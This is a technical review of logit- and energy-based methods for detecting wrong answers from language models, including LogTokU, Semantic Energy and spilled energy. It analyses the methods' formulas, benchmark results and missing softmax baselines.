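Zhou and colleagues also found that large logits do not always reflect knowledge. They had GPT-4.1 mini rewrite some of the passages supporting a set of questions so that they suggested a wrong answer. They then selected questions that a model mostly got right without a passage and mostly got wrong with a misleading one. On these questions, EU fell for Qwen and Gemma and became more tightly concentrated for all three models. If EU measured a lack of knowledge, it should have risen, because the passage contradicted what the model had learned.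 In one example, Qwen was given a false claim that "Oliver Trump" had won the 2024 US election, and it repeated the name with larger logits than it had given to "Joe Biden" without the claim. Evidently, a sentence in the prompt can raise the logits as effectively as thousands of training examples can.

Evidence scores may work better when a model learns them from labels. *UT-ACA* (2026) trained evidential classifiers to find uncertain tokens from the internal states of Llama 3.1 8B. One reached a mean accuracy of 70.9%, compared with 57.4% for an untrained rule based on the spread of the ten largest logits. Training on labelled examples pushes a classifier's evidence to track errors, which ordinary cross-entropy training doesn't do.

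### Scoring a closed model through a proxy

Most commercial models don't return raw logits, so LogTokU can't score them directly. Cui and colleagues get around this by computing the scores from a small open model that reads the closed model's answers:

1. Collect ten answers from the closed model to each of 100 prompts.
2. Fine-tune a Llama 3 model with 3 billion parameters, the proxy, to produce similar answers.
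3. Train a second network to tell the proxy's answers from the closed model's, and train the proxy to make this difficult.
4. Feed each new question and the closed model's answer to the proxy, and compute AU and EU from the proxy's logits.

The table gives AUROCs for GPT-4's answers, in per cent. The alternatives sample several answers from GPT-4 and measure how much they agree.

| Questions | Best sampling method | Proxy |
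|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 66.1 | 80.8 |
| BioASQ (biomedical) | 65.8 | 69.9 |
| TriviaQA | 57.6 | 68.9 |

The proxy needs only one answer from the closed model, which makes it much cheaper to run. But it is doubtful that it measures GPT-4's uncertainty. The same small model already scored 77.8% on TruthfulQA without fine-tuning, so training it to imitate GPT-4 added only three points. AU and EU also depend only on the proxy's largest logits at each position, regardless of which token GPT-4 chose there, so an unexpected word in GPT-4's answer affects the score only through later positions.

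For Llama 2 70B, whose logits are available, the proxy beat LogTokU applied to the model's own logits on all three question sets. On TruthfulQA, the proxy's AUROC was 80.2%, compared with 72.2% using the model's own logits. Cui and colleagues attribute this to small models being less overconfident. Another possibility is that the proxy's logits mostly reflect how difficult or unusual the text is, which would help predict any model's errors.

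Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*, found that a promising score for finding a small model's arithmetic errors did no better than a rule that counted digits and operations in the question. The proxy's main comparison has no such control and doesn't include the proxy's ordinary log-probability for the answer, so it's unclear whether treating logits as evidence contributed to the result.

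### Semantic entropy and its blind spot

Semantic Energy starts from semantic entropy. To group the sampled answers by meaning, a second model usually compares them in pairs and puts two answers into the same group if each implies the other. The entropy is then

H = −Σ P(group) × log P(group)

where P(group) adds up the probabilities of the answers in the group, after rescaling so that all the sampled answers total 1. *CoE* (2026) uses length-normalised probabilities here, and Pishehvar and colleagues simply count answers. With counting, five answers of which four mean Paris and one means London have an entropy of 0.50. Five answers with different meanings have an entropy of 1.61, the maximum for five, and five with the same meaning have an entropy of zero.

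Semantic entropy is a strong alternative on factual questions. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) reports that it has an average AUROC of 0.826 on TriviaQA, compared with 0.646 for the log-likelihood of the whole answer. It takes more compute because the model has to answer every question several times.

It cannot detect a wrong answer that the model repeats every time. If all five samples give Lyon as the capital of France, the entropy is zero, just as it would be if they all gave Paris. Common misconceptions are a likely source of such errors. On TruthfulQA, *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) found an AUROC of only 0.58, with an average entropy of 0.060 for right answers and 0.115 for wrong ones.

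A model's internal state may still indicate uncertainty that its samples don't reveal. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a mathematics question on which a small Qwen model's samples agreed on a wrong answer. The entropy was low, but the model's hidden state lay close to a direction associated with uncertainty. Semantic Energy is meant to detect such uncertainty from the logits, which the network computes from the final hidden state.

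### How Semantic Energy works

In *Semantic Energy*, Ma and colleagues keep the sampling and grouping but replace the probabilities with token energies:

1. Sample n answers to the question.
2. Group them by meaning.
3. Average the token energies within each answer.
4. For each group, add up these averages and divide by n.

A lower result means a more reliable group. Because the last step divides by the total number of samples, a group's energy equals its share of the samples times its average energy. Suppose four of five answers mean Paris, with an average logit of 20, and one means London, with an average logit of 22. The energies are 0.8 × −20 = −16 for Paris and 0.2 × −22 = −4.4 for London. London would need an average logit above 80 to have the lower energy. When the answers form several groups, the method is therefore close to counting votes, with the logits making a smaller adjustment.

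This also makes the sign of the logits matter. If every answer had an average logit of −2, as could happen in a model trained with a strong z-loss, the energies would be 1.6 for Paris and 0.4 for London, so London would look more reliable with one vote than Paris with four.

The softmax denominator sums the exponentials of the logits over the model's vocabulary. Ma and colleagues justify using unnormalised logits by arguing that this sum should cover every continuation possible in the real world, including those the model doesn't know. A token's corrected log-probability would then be its logit minus the logarithm of this larger denominator. They assume "for simplicity" that the larger denominator is constant, so they use the negative logit to measure uncertainty.

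In terms of the identity above, this assumes that the log-sum-exp measures how much of the space of possible real-world continuations the model covers. Any advantage of token energy over negative log-probability depends on this assumption, because if the model's denominator were constant, the two scores would differ only by a constant and would rank tokens in the same order.

### What the experiments found

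Ma and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B and Baidu's ERNIE-21B-A3B on TriviaQA and Chinese SimpleQA, both sets of short factual questions. They also looked separately at questions whose sampled answers all fell into a single group. The AUROCs are in per cent.

| Model and questions | Semantic entropy | Semantic Energy | Semantic Energy, single group | Wrong answers, single group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, Chinese SimpleQA | 71.6 | 76.1 | 66.7 | 44% |
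| Qwen3, TriviaQA | 69.6 | 74.8 | 62.1 | 25% |
| ERNIE, Chinese SimpleQA | 77.4 | 80.2 | 58.9 | 23% |
| ERNIE, TriviaQA | 75.1 | 81.0 | 65.8 | 14% |

The last column follows from semantic entropy's precision in the single-group case, where its AUROC is 50% and its precision equals the share of right answers. The blind spot is a practical problem, because when Qwen3 gave the same answer to a Chinese question every time, that answer was wrong in 44% of cases.

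Semantic Energy improved AUROC by 2.8 to 5.9 points over all questions and by 8.9 to 16.7 points in the single-group case. But with a threshold that accepted 95% of right answers, it still accepted 64% to 75% of wrong ones over all questions and 80% to 88% in the single-group case.

### The missing comparisons

The single-group results can't separate the contribution of the log-sum-exp from that of ordinary log-probability. They are also a weak test, because semantic entropy is constant on these questions and any score with some relation to correctness would beat it.

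*The Alignment Tax* (2026) reports a score that does so using only softmax probabilities. In its experiments, all ten samples fell into one group for 40% of the questions, and semantic entropy again had an AUROC of 0.500 on those questions. The average entropy of the next-token probabilities within a single answer had an AUROC of 0.603. *The Alignment Tax* describes this as comparable to Semantic Energy, whose single-group AUROC it puts at about 0.565. That figure comes from treating the reported gain of 13 points as a gain of 13 per cent. The four single-group AUROCs above average 0.634. The two studies used different questions and groupings, so the gap between 0.603 and 0.634 doesn't show which score is better.

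The most useful comparison would be with the average log-probability of the same answers. When all the sampled answers fall into one group, Semantic Energy is their average token energy, which equals the average negative log-probability minus the average log-sum-exp. Ma and colleagues could have computed both parts separately from the logits they already had. If log-probability alone had reached 66.7% on the Chinese questions with Qwen3, the log-sum-exp would have added nothing to that result.

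Pishehvar and colleagues point out that log-probability can in principle catch an error that a model repeats, because the model may still give low probabilities to the tokens of its answer. But on their synthetic arithmetic questions it did worse than chance in four measurements, so its success can't be taken for granted.

Across all questions, Semantic Energy should also be compared with a ranking based only on each group's share of the samples. Semantic entropy gives one score to a whole question, while Semantic Energy scores each group separately. If a model answers Paris four times and London once, semantic entropy gives both answers the same score, whereas a vote count ranks Paris higher. Depending on which sampled answers Ma and colleagues labelled, some of the 2.8 to 5.9 points could come from this difference rather than from the use of logits. They compared grouped energies with the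 energies of individual answers and found that grouping helped considerably. This fits the idea that agreement between samples accounts for much of the score's performance, but a ranking by group share alone would have tested it directly.

There is little independent evidence on Semantic Energy. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) uses it as one of six uncertainty measures that serve as inputs to models that predict errors. This is a reasonable way to build a detector, but it doesn't isolate what the raw logits contribute.

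## Energy differences between successive tokens

The energy score and token energy each describe one position in a text. Adrian Minut, Hazem Dewidar and Iacopo Masi compare two neighbouring positions instead. In *Spilled Energy in Large Language Models*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, they propose a score called spilled energy:

spilled energy = log-sum-exp one step later − logit of the chosen token

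One argument is that the two energy values compared across successive tokens should be equal, so a gap between them is a sign of error. Computing this gap requires raw logits but no labelled examples or further training.

Suppose a model answers the question about the capital of France with "Paris", which has a logit of 4. At the next step, the logits are 3 for a full stop, 2 for a comma and 0 for "and", and all other tokens have negligible weight. The exponentials sum to 28.475, so the log-sum-exp is 3.349 and the spilled energy of "Paris" is 3.349 − 4 = −0.651. If the model had instead written "London", which has a logit of 0, the logits at the next step might have been 2, 2 and 1. Their log-sum-exp is 2.862, so the spilled energy of "London" is 2.862 − 0 = 2.862. The wrong answer has the higher value, as intended.

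The paper is inconsistent about the sign of the energy difference. Its definition in terms of energies equals the log-sum-exp minus the logit, as in the example, but the expansion on the same line is the logit minus the log-sum-exp. Only the first version fits the paper's statement that wrong answers get higher values, because it gives tokens with low logits high scores. The slides for *Spilled Energy in Large Language Models* give the second formula but still describe a large value as an indication of hallucination.

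Minut and colleagues also test "marginal energy", which is the energy score at one token with T = 1. A third score, spilled energy multiplied by the size of the marginal energy, did worse on average than spilled energy alone.

### How spilled energy relates to log-probability

Log-probability uses the log-sum-exp from the same step as the logit, and spilled energy uses the one from the next step, so

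spilled energy = −log p(token) + (next log-sum-exp − current log-sum-exp)

In the example, the current log-sum-exp is 4.185 for both cities:

| Token | −log p | Change in log-sum-exp | Spilled energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 0.185 | −0.836 | −0.651 |
| London | 4.185 | −1.323 | 2.862 |

Most of the difference between the two cities comes from ordinary log-probability. Spilled energy can beat log-probability at finding errors only if the change in the log-sum-exp itself helps identify them.

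Adding the same constant to every logit at every position doesn't affect spilled energy, because the constant cancels between the two steps. This is an advantage over the energy score. But a shift that depends on the context doesn't cancel. If the network added 5 to every logit after "Paris", the probabilities would stay the same, but the spilled energy of "Paris" would rise from −0.651 to 4.349, and "London" would look like the better answer.

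When the log-sum-exp is the same at both steps, spilled energy equals −log p, so it provides the same information as softmax confidence. A strong enough z-loss would make the log-sum-exp the same at both steps, as would computing the score from a complete set of log-probabilities instead of raw logits.

### The argument that the gap should be zero

The theoretical case for spilled energy starts from the chain rule of probability:

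1. The probability of the next token is a fraction. The numerator is the probability of the text with that token, and the denominator is the probability of the text without it.
2. Softmax is also a fraction, with the exponential of the chosen logit above and the sum of all the exponentials below.
3. If the two numerators correspond, and so do the two denominators, then the chosen logit represents the text up to and including the new token.
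4. At the next step, that same text is the denominator, so the log-sum-exp represents it too. The two numbers should therefore agree.

Minut and colleagues work through this in an appendix for a text of three tokens. The energy of the first two tokens appears twice, once as a logit when the model produces the second token and once as a log-sum-exp when it produces the third. In the total for the whole text, the two terms have opposite signs and should cancel. They accept that neither the architecture nor the training loss makes the terms equal in magnitude, but hold that the goal of modelling language requires it.

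The third step is wrong because two fractions can be equal even when their numerators differ, as with 1/2 and 3/6. Cross-entropy depends only on the value of the fraction, so a model can predict every token perfectly regardless of how large the numerators are.

Another appendix proves that the constants needed to turn the two energies into probabilities are equal, but the proof compares the numerator and denominator of a single step. The constants for successive steps are sums over texts of different lengths, so they can differ. Even if the logit and the next log-sum-exp both tracked the probability of the text perfectly, the gap between them would have to be the same for all texts of that length, but not necessarily zero.

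A model can obey the chain rule exactly and still have nonzero spilled energy. For example, a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens whose logits are all zero gives each token a probability of 0.00001 at every step. Its log-sum-exp is always log 100,000, or about 11.5, so every token has a spilled energy of about 11.5. The paper derives the same value, with the opposite sign, as the limit of spilled energy at very high temperatures.

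A zero gap would also require the chosen tokens' logits to keep falling as the text got longer. If each log-sum-exp equalled the previous chosen logit, then every chosen logit would equal the one before it plus the new token's log-probability. At an average log-probability of −2 per token, the logit of the thousandth token would be about 2,000 below that of the first. A model like Gemma 2, which keeps its logits between −30 and 30, could sustain this fall for only about thirty tokens.

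### The same gap as a reward

The gap has a different meaning in a paper on the relation between two kinds of model. An energy-based model of whole responses gives each response a total score and turns the scores into probabilities by a softmax over all possible responses. Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025), in *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models*, show how to convert exactly between such a model and one that writes a token at a time. They split the total score into a reward for each token:

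reward = logit of the chosen token − log-sum-exp one step later

This is spilled energy with the sign reversed. The token that ends the response has no next step, so its reward is just its logit.

Suppose the model writes "Paris" and a full stop, after which it can only end the response, and the end token has a logit of 1.

| Token | Logit | Next log-sum-exp | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 4 | 3.349 | 0.651 |
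| Full stop | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| End of response | 1 | none | 1 |

The rewards add up to 3.651. Subtracting the log-sum-exp at the first step, 4.185, gives −0.534, which is the log-probability of the whole response. The product of the token probabilities is 0.831 × 0.705 × 1 = 0.586, whose logarithm is also −0.534.

If the network adds 5 to every logit at the step after "Paris", the reward for "Paris" drops to −4.349 and the reward for the full stop rises to 7, but the total is still 3.651. Such a shift moves reward between neighbouring tokens without changing the probability of any response.

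Blondel and colleagues prove that the conversion works for any rewards. They also point out that if a total score doesn't split naturally into rewards for each token, one can assign all of it to the last step. Every earlier reward is then zero, which is the condition Minut and colleagues expect a correct model to meet. A zero gap is one of many ways to represent the same probabilities, so a nonzero gap doesn't make a model inconsistent.

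Blondel and colleagues review reinforcement learning methods that train a model to satisfy this equation for rewards fixed in advance. In a model trained that way, the gap would measure the reward for a token and would not need to be zero. Ordinary cross-entropy training doesn't determine the gap.

Spilled energy may still detect errors. It contains the log-probability, which often helps, and the change in the log-sum-exp might also be informative. But evidence that the score works has to come from experiments.

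### Sums with altered answers

The first experiment used additions of 13-digit numbers. Minut and colleagues paired correct answers with wrong ones, which they made by adding a random amount to the correct sum. The amount was between 1,000 and 10,000 in the easy version, 100 and 1,000 in the medium version, and 1 and 10 in the hard version. They measured the scores on Llama 3 8B (with and without post-training), Qwen3 8B and a post-trained Mistral 7B.

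Wrong answers had higher spilled energy in all three versions. The paper reports that spilled energy separated right from wrong answers better than the raw logit did, especially in the hard version. It shows the results as curves, without AUROC figures.

Errors inserted into a text are easier to detect than errors a model makes itself. A model that can do the addition will give an altered digit a low logit and a low probability, so softmax confidence should detect it too. But when a model gets a sum wrong itself, it has usually given the wrong digit a high logit.

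### The nine benchmarks

The second experiment used answers that the models wrote themselves. The benchmarks were:

- TriviaQA, a set of factual questions
- HotpotQA, whose questions combine several facts, and HotpotQA-WC, which adds supporting text
- Movies, a set of questions about films
- Math
- MNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another
- IMDB, which asks whether a film review is positive
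- Winogrande and Winobias, which ask what an ambiguous word refers to

Minut and colleagues compared their scores with three alternatives. The first was the raw logit of the answer token. The second was the probability the model gave to "true" when asked whether its answer was true. The third was a probe, a small classifier trained on labelled answers to predict errors from the model's internal state, using a method that Hadas Orgad and colleagues published in 2025.

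An answer can have several tokens, so their scores must be pooled, for example by taking the lowest ("min") or highest ("max"). The table gives the average AUROC (%) over the nine benchmarks. "Chat" marks the post-trained version of each model.

| Score | Llama 3 chat | Llama 3 base | Mistral chat | Mistral base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model | 51.29 | 54.90 | 55.88 | 51.36 |
| Raw logit, max | 54.62 | 56.89 | 63.44 | 49.51 |
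| Probes | 64.16 | 62.84 | 65.56 | 62.11 |
| Marginal energy, max | 65.72 | 59.36 | 53.68 | 74.59 |
| Marginal energy, min | 62.93 | 57.68 | 71.12 | 77.19 |
| Spilled energy, min | 73.16 | 68.69 | 77.49 | 73.94 |

Spilled energy had the highest average on three of the four models. On base Mistral, marginal energy scored higher with either kind of pooling, even though it uses only one position. Marginal energy also scored higher than spilled energy on a Gemma model with 1 billion parameters (72.77% to 68.67%), but lower on the version with 4 billion (73.33% to 75.89%).

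The probe averages include each probe's result on the dataset it was trained on, although they are meant to show how well probes work on other datasets. Leaving those results out lowers the average for the Llama chat model from 64.16% to 61.4%, which increases spilled energy's lead. The probes averaged 86.4% on their own datasets. The next table separates the two cases for this model, with figures rounded to whole numbers.

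| Benchmark | Raw logit | Probe from another dataset | Probe from the same dataset | Spilled energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA-WC | 91 | 57 | 76 | 93 |
| Movies | 44 | 65 | 82 | 89 |
| TriviaQA | 69 | 61 | 84 | 87 |
| HotpotQA | 73 | 65 | 83 | 86 |
| MNLI | 26 | 57 | 91 | 74 |
| Math | 58 | 63 | 95 | 66 |
| Winobias | 40 | 64 | 93 | 61 |
| Winogrande | 49 | 56 | 78 | 55 |
| IMDB | 42 | 67 | 96 | 48 |

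On the four sets of factual questions, spilled energy outperformed even the probes trained on the same dataset, but it scored 17 to 48 points below them on the other five datasets. A developer with labelled examples of a task like IMDB would clearly do better to train a probe.

Spilled energy performed close to chance on Winogrande for every model, with AUROCs from 48% to 55%. It did little better on Winobias and IMDB. Minut and colleagues attribute the large spread between benchmarks to the method's lack of training, which makes its performance depend on how each model's energies behave in a given domain. The average of 73% is therefore a poor guide to performance on a new task.

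On MNLI, spilled energy reached 99.97% on base Llama 3, and marginal energy reached 100.00% on the larger Gemma model. A score with no training is unlikely to detect every reasoning error, so the right and wrong answers may have differed in some simpler way, such as using label words with different typical logits. Without MNLI, the average for spilled energy on base Llama 3 falls from 68.69% to 64.8%.

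### What "min" and "max" mean

The IMDB results suggest a problem with how the paper reports pooling. If an answer is a single token, such as "positive", its lowest, highest, mean and last values are the same, so every kind of pooling should give the same AUROC. For marginal energy on base Llama 3, the highest, mean and last values all give 48.29%, but the lowest gives 51.71%.

The two figures add up to 100, as happens when a score keeps its values but reverses its direction. The figures for marginal energy also add up to 100 on all six models, including the Llama chat model, where "max" gives 85.63% and "min" gives 14.37%. So do those for spilled energy and the raw logit on IMDB wherever the paper reports both. The choice of "min" or "max" therefore apparently determines both which token counts and whether a high value means a right or wrong answer.

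This makes it hard to know why "min" worked best for spilled energy. On the Llama chat model, spilled energy averaged 73.16% with "min" and 50.07% with "max". The advantage could come from choosing a better token, choosing the right direction, or both.

The sign of the formula also matters when taking the minimum over an answer's tokens. Suppose an answer has two tokens with spilled energies of −0.65 and 2.86. The minimum is −0.65, which belongs to the less suspicious token. With the opposite sign, the values are 0.65 and −2.86, and the minimum belongs to the more suspicious token. Picking the most suspicious token makes more sense for an error detector, so the benchmark results may use the opposite sign from the paper's definition. A detector built from the definition would differ from one built from its expansion.

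The best direction in which to read marginal energy varies between models. With "max" pooling on MNLI, its AUROC was 89.90% on the Llama chat model and 10.93% on base Llama 3. On Mistral the order was reversed, with 17.62% for the chat model and 96.03% for the base model. Reversing the score would turn an AUROC of 10.93% into 89.07%, but labelled examples are needed to know when to reverse it. Spilled energy with "min" pooling is safer, because its AUROC never fell below 43% on any model or benchmark.

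The comparison with the raw logit has the same problem. The main results report the logit only with "max" pooling. An appendix table also reports it with "min" pooling for base Llama 3, where it averages 72.57%, compared with 68.69% for spilled energy. Since spilled energy is the token energy (the negative logit) plus the next log-sum-exp, adding the log-sum-exp seems to have made detection worse on that model. For the Llama chat model on MNLI, reversing the logit's sign would raise its score from 25.52% to 74.48%, about level with spilled energy.

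Minut and colleagues also argue that instruction tuning makes the logit a less useful signal and spilled energy a more useful one. Spilled energy did improve in both pairs of models. The logit's average fell by about two points from base Llama 3 to its chat version, but rose by 14 points for Mistral.

### The missing softmax baseline

The paper's tables don't include softmax probability. The raw logit is not a substitute, because it still includes the log-sum-exp of its own step. Part of spilled energy's lead over the logit could come from subtracting a log-sum-exp of roughly the right size, which log-probability also does.

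The comparison would take almost no extra work. For each answer, a researcher could compute −log p over the same tokens, with the same pooling and direction, and compare its AUROC with that of spilled energy. Any difference would show what the change in the log-sum-exp contributes. The current benchmark results show that spilled energy can find errors on factual questions, but not that it finds more of them than ordinary softmax confidence.

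### Finding the tokens that carry the answer

In "The capital of Italy is Rome", only "Rome" answers the question. Minut and colleagues compute their scores only on such tokens. When a task has a fixed set of labels, they find the label by matching text. For open questions, they give the question and the answer to a second model, Mistral 7B, and ask it to extract the short answer. They check that the extracted words occur in the original, and leave the example out if five attempts fail.

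Extraction succeeded for 87% to 94% of examples, depending on the benchmark. The AUROCs therefore exclude up to 13% of answers, including those that the second model classified as not answering the question. A deployed system would still have to handle these answers.

Spilled energy depends heavily on this step. Averaged over the four models in the main table, restricting the scores to the answer tokens improved them as follows:

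| Score | AUROC on answer tokens | Gain from locating them |
|---|---|---|
| Spilled energy, min | 73.32 | 24.06 |
| Marginal energy, min | 67.23 | 20.02 |
| Marginal energy, max | 63.34 | 3.62 |
| Raw logit, max | 56.12 | 9.23 |

The paper labels the gains as percentages. The AUROC of spilled energy over the full answer was about 49%, no better than guessing, if these are percentage points, or about 59% if they are relative increases. In either case, the method requires no training of its own, but it needs another language model or a fixed list of labels to work well on long answers.

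Spilled energy gives false alarms on tokens that have nothing to do with whether an answer is true, mostly punctuation marks and the first words of sentences. Minut and colleagues explain that many tokens could plausibly come next at these points. This is consistent with the formula, since the low probability of such tokens raises the spilled energy even if the sentence is true. The low probability also misleads softmax confidence.

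Locating the answer doesn't prevent every detection failure. The paper's examples of successful detection include some absurd errors, such as naming a house cat as the largest mammal and Pablo Escobar as the painter of the *Mona Lisa*. Its examples of failed detection include a more plausible error, naming Buzz Aldrin as the first person to walk on the Moon, and simple arithmetic errors, such as giving 10 as the square root of 64, despite the good results on 13-digit sums.

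## How softmax, temperature and energy compare at finding wrong answers

The papers that introduced Semantic Energy and spilled energy do not compare either method with ordinary token probability on the same answers. Other researchers have published such comparisons, usually because they needed baselines for their own detectors.

Two of these studies use the full energy score, computed from the log-sum-exp. In *D2HScore*, Ding, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: Llama 2, Llama 3.1, Qwen1.5 and two models that DeepSeek trained to imitate the reasoning of its larger R1. The questions were multiple-choice (MMLU and Belebele, a reading test) or mathematics and science problems (GSM8K, its French and Japanese versions, and TheoremQA). The models reasoned step by step, and an answer counted as right only if it matched the reference exactly. The researchers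 used the top token's probability as softmax confidence, and averaged both this and the energy score over the whole response.

In *HIDE and Seek*, Chatterjee, Goel and Chakraborty (2025) compared energy with perplexity, which ranks answers exactly as mean log-probability does. Their models included Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B. The questions came from RACE, SQuAD, Natural Questions and TriviaQA, and only the first two sets included a passage to read. In the figures below, an answer counts as right if its sentence embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, was close enough to that of the reference answer.

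The other two studies use the raw logit of each token, which is the token energy with its sign reversed. In *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) scored only the tokens that carry the answer, which they located with GPT-4o. They tested six pretrained Llama and Mistral models with 1 to 70 billion parameters on PopQA (facts about people and things, many of them obscure), TriviaQA, HotpotQA and Natural Questions. They do not say how they decided which answers were right.

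Rajwal, Das and Ghosal (2026), in *Do LLMs Know a Good Hypothesis When They See One?*, gave seven open models the background and research question of 1,323 scientific papers. For each paper, the models scored 16 candidate hypotheses, one of which was the paper's own. The models were ranking text they did not write, and the test is not independent because Rajwal and colleagues propose the raw-logit score themselves.

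The table gives average AUROCs as percentages. For the hypotheses, the figure is the percentage of pairs in which the right hypothesis ranked above a wrong one from the same paper.

| Study and test | Energy-based score | Softmax | Energy-based | Energy-based score ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues, multiple choice | Log-sum-exp | 61.0 | 65.5 | 6 of 7 |
| Ding and colleagues, problems | Log-sum-exp | 58.7 | 56.2 | 3 of 11 |
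| Chatterjee and colleagues, Llama | Log-sum-exp | 53.0 | 39.6 | 0 of 12 |
| Chatterjee and colleagues, Gemma 2 | Log-sum-exp | 44.7 | 67.1 | 6 of 8 |
| Luo and colleagues, lowest token | Raw logit | 58.7 | 68.4 | 20 of 24 |
| Luo and colleagues, mean of tokens | Raw logit | 61.8 | 60.6 | 10 of 24 |
| Luo and colleagues, highest token | Raw logit | 58.8 | 51.7 | 5 of 24 |
| Rajwal and colleagues, hypotheses | Raw logit | 71.6 | 68.5 | 3 of 7 |

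### Where energy wins and where it loses

The D2HScore figures leave out two of the paper's 20 comparisons because the softmax and energy scores in them seem to come from different sets of answers. FPR95 is the number of wrong answers accepted divided by the total number of wrong answers, so two methods tested on the same answers should have the same denominator. For Llama 3.1 on MMLU, the softmax figure of 88.12% fits 282 out of 320, but the energy figure of 80.97% fits 217 out of 268 and no whole number out of 320. For Llama 2 on TheoremQA, the figures fit totals of 674 wrong answers for softmax and 700 for energy. Energy did better in both comparisons.

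Energy scored higher than softmax in nine of the 18 remaining comparisons and lower in the other nine, and four of the gaps were smaller than one point. Softmax averaged 59.6% overall and energy 59.8%. Energy did better on multiple choice and worse on problems, but much of its multiple-choice lead comes from a single result. On Belebele, where Llama 3.1 gave only 71 wrong answers, energy reached 77.9% and softmax 57.0%. Without this result, energy's average lead on multiple choice falls from 4.5 points to 1.8.

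In *HIDE and Seek*, energy did worse than perplexity in every comparison on the Llama models but better in most of those on Gemma 2. Energy's best result was 92.3% for the Gemma 2 chat model on TriviaQA, where perplexity scored 32.1%. On Natural Questions, energy scored only 25.9% for the chat version of Llama 3.2 3B. Averaged over all five models, both methods were close to guessing, at 49.7% for perplexity and 50.6% for energy.

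The lowest-token row gives the best evidence that the overall size of the logits helps find wrong answers. The lowest logit and the lowest probability rank answers differently only because a token's log-probability is its logit minus the log-sum-exp. Using the logit instead of the probability raised the average AUROC by almost ten points.

The gain varied greatly between question sets:

| Question set | Lowest probability | Lowest logit |
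|---|---|---|
| PopQA | 61.1 | 83.0 |
| TriviaQA | 57.4 | 69.7 |
| HotpotQA | 61.4 | 66.4 |
| Natural Questions | 54.7 | 54.4 |

PopQA includes many obscure subjects, so the large gain there fits the idea that logits track familiarity. Natural Questions consists of real Google searches, and the log-sum-exp did not change the average there. The gain was smallest for the largest model, Llama 3 70B, at 4.3 points, compared with 14 points for each of the two Mistral models.

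Even the PopQA result does not show that softmax discards the useful part of the energy score, because the probabilities preserve everything in the log-sum-exp except the mean logit. Recomputing the score without the mean logit would show whether the useful part is lost.

On scientific hypotheses, the raw logit did better than log-probability for Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral 7B, but worse for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 4 12B, Phi-4 and GPT-OSS 20B. On average, the models ranked the right hypothesis first for 33.1% of papers using log-probability and 32.8% using the raw logit.

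However, the raw logit was far less consistent across the seven models than log-probability. Log-probability put the right hypothesis first in 69% to 74% of pairs, depending on the model, while the raw logit did so in 46% to 82%. All seven models put the right hypothesis first for 167 papers under log-probability, but for only three under the raw logit. A developer could therefore roughly predict how well log-probability would work on a new model, but would have to test the raw logit first.

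Rajwal and colleagues suggest that soft-capping may explain why the raw logit failed on Gemma 2, since the cap compresses large logits. They add that Gemma 4 does not have the same cap, although its configuration on Hugging Face sets one at 30. The cap is a doubtful explanation on its own because energy did best on the Gemma 2 family in *HIDE and Seek*, although *HIDE and Seek* tested a larger version of the model and a different energy-based score.

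### What a temperature changes

*D2HScore* also reports softmax confidence at a temperature of 0.7. In the 18 comparisons with matching answers, this temperature lowered the AUROC in 12 and raised it in six, with changes ranging from −1.4 to +0.6 points.

| Questions | T = 1 | T = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 61.0 | 60.7 |
| Problems with open answers | 58.7 | 58.4 |

The two excluded comparisons show apparent gains of 7.1 and 2.3 points, the largest in the study. These gains are more likely to come from the mismatched sets of answers than from the temperature.

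The effect at a particular threshold can be larger. For the DeepSeek model based on Llama, FPR95 on Belebele rose from 20.9% to 27.1%, so the detector accepted 48 of the 177 wrong answers instead of 37. FPR95 got worse in 13 of the 18 comparisons.

Ding and colleagues describe this baseline as a calibration method, but they set the temperature by hand, to 0.7. Chat models are usually overconfident, so this probably moved the confidence in the wrong direction. The result shows that a modest change in temperature hardly affects error detection, but it is little evidence of what a fitted temperature of 2 or 3 would do.

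The temperatures Rabanser and Papernot fitted for Gemma 3 4B did not improve error detection either, so there is little reason to expect temperature scaling to help much in finding wrong answers.

The energy score in *D2HScore* also uses T = 0.7, whereas Liu and colleagues recommend T = 1. The study tested no other value, but we can estimate the effect from the formula. If two tokens tie for the top logit and the rest are negligible, the negative energy exceeds that logit by 0.693 at T = 1 and by 0.485 at T = 0.7. If the top token has a probability of 0.99 and there is one rival, changing the temperature from 1 to 0.7 changes the energy by only 0.009. In a response where nine tokens out of ten are this certain and the tenth is a two-way tie, the average energy changes by about 0.03. The top logits of two responses could easily differ by more than that, so the two temperatures should give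 similar rankings unless many positions have many plausible tokens.

### Answer length and automatic grading

Automatic grading can mark a right answer wrong because it is too long. In an example from Chatterjee and colleagues, Llama 3 8B was asked who was the target of the failed "Bomb Plot" of 1944. It replied in a full sentence that the target was Adolf Hitler, then repeated the question. One of their grading methods requires a ROUGE-L overlap above 0.5 with the reference answer. If the reference is "Adolf Hitler", only two of the sentence's twelve words match. Even without the repeated question, the usual formula gives an overlap of 0.29, so the method marks the right answer wrong.

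Perplexity's AUROC can also fall below 50% when a model answers correctly, then repeats the question, and the response is labeled incorrect. Repeated text is easy to predict, so it lowers perplexity and makes the response look more reliable. Such labels may partly explain why perplexity had an AUROC of 38.2% for this model on TriviaQA.

Average AUROCs with the sentence-embedding labels were within three points of those with ROUGE-L labels. This agreement is only weakly reassuring, because both methods compare the whole response with a short reference. Labels from a language model could change the AUROCs much more, as they did in the earlier tests of perplexity on Mistral.

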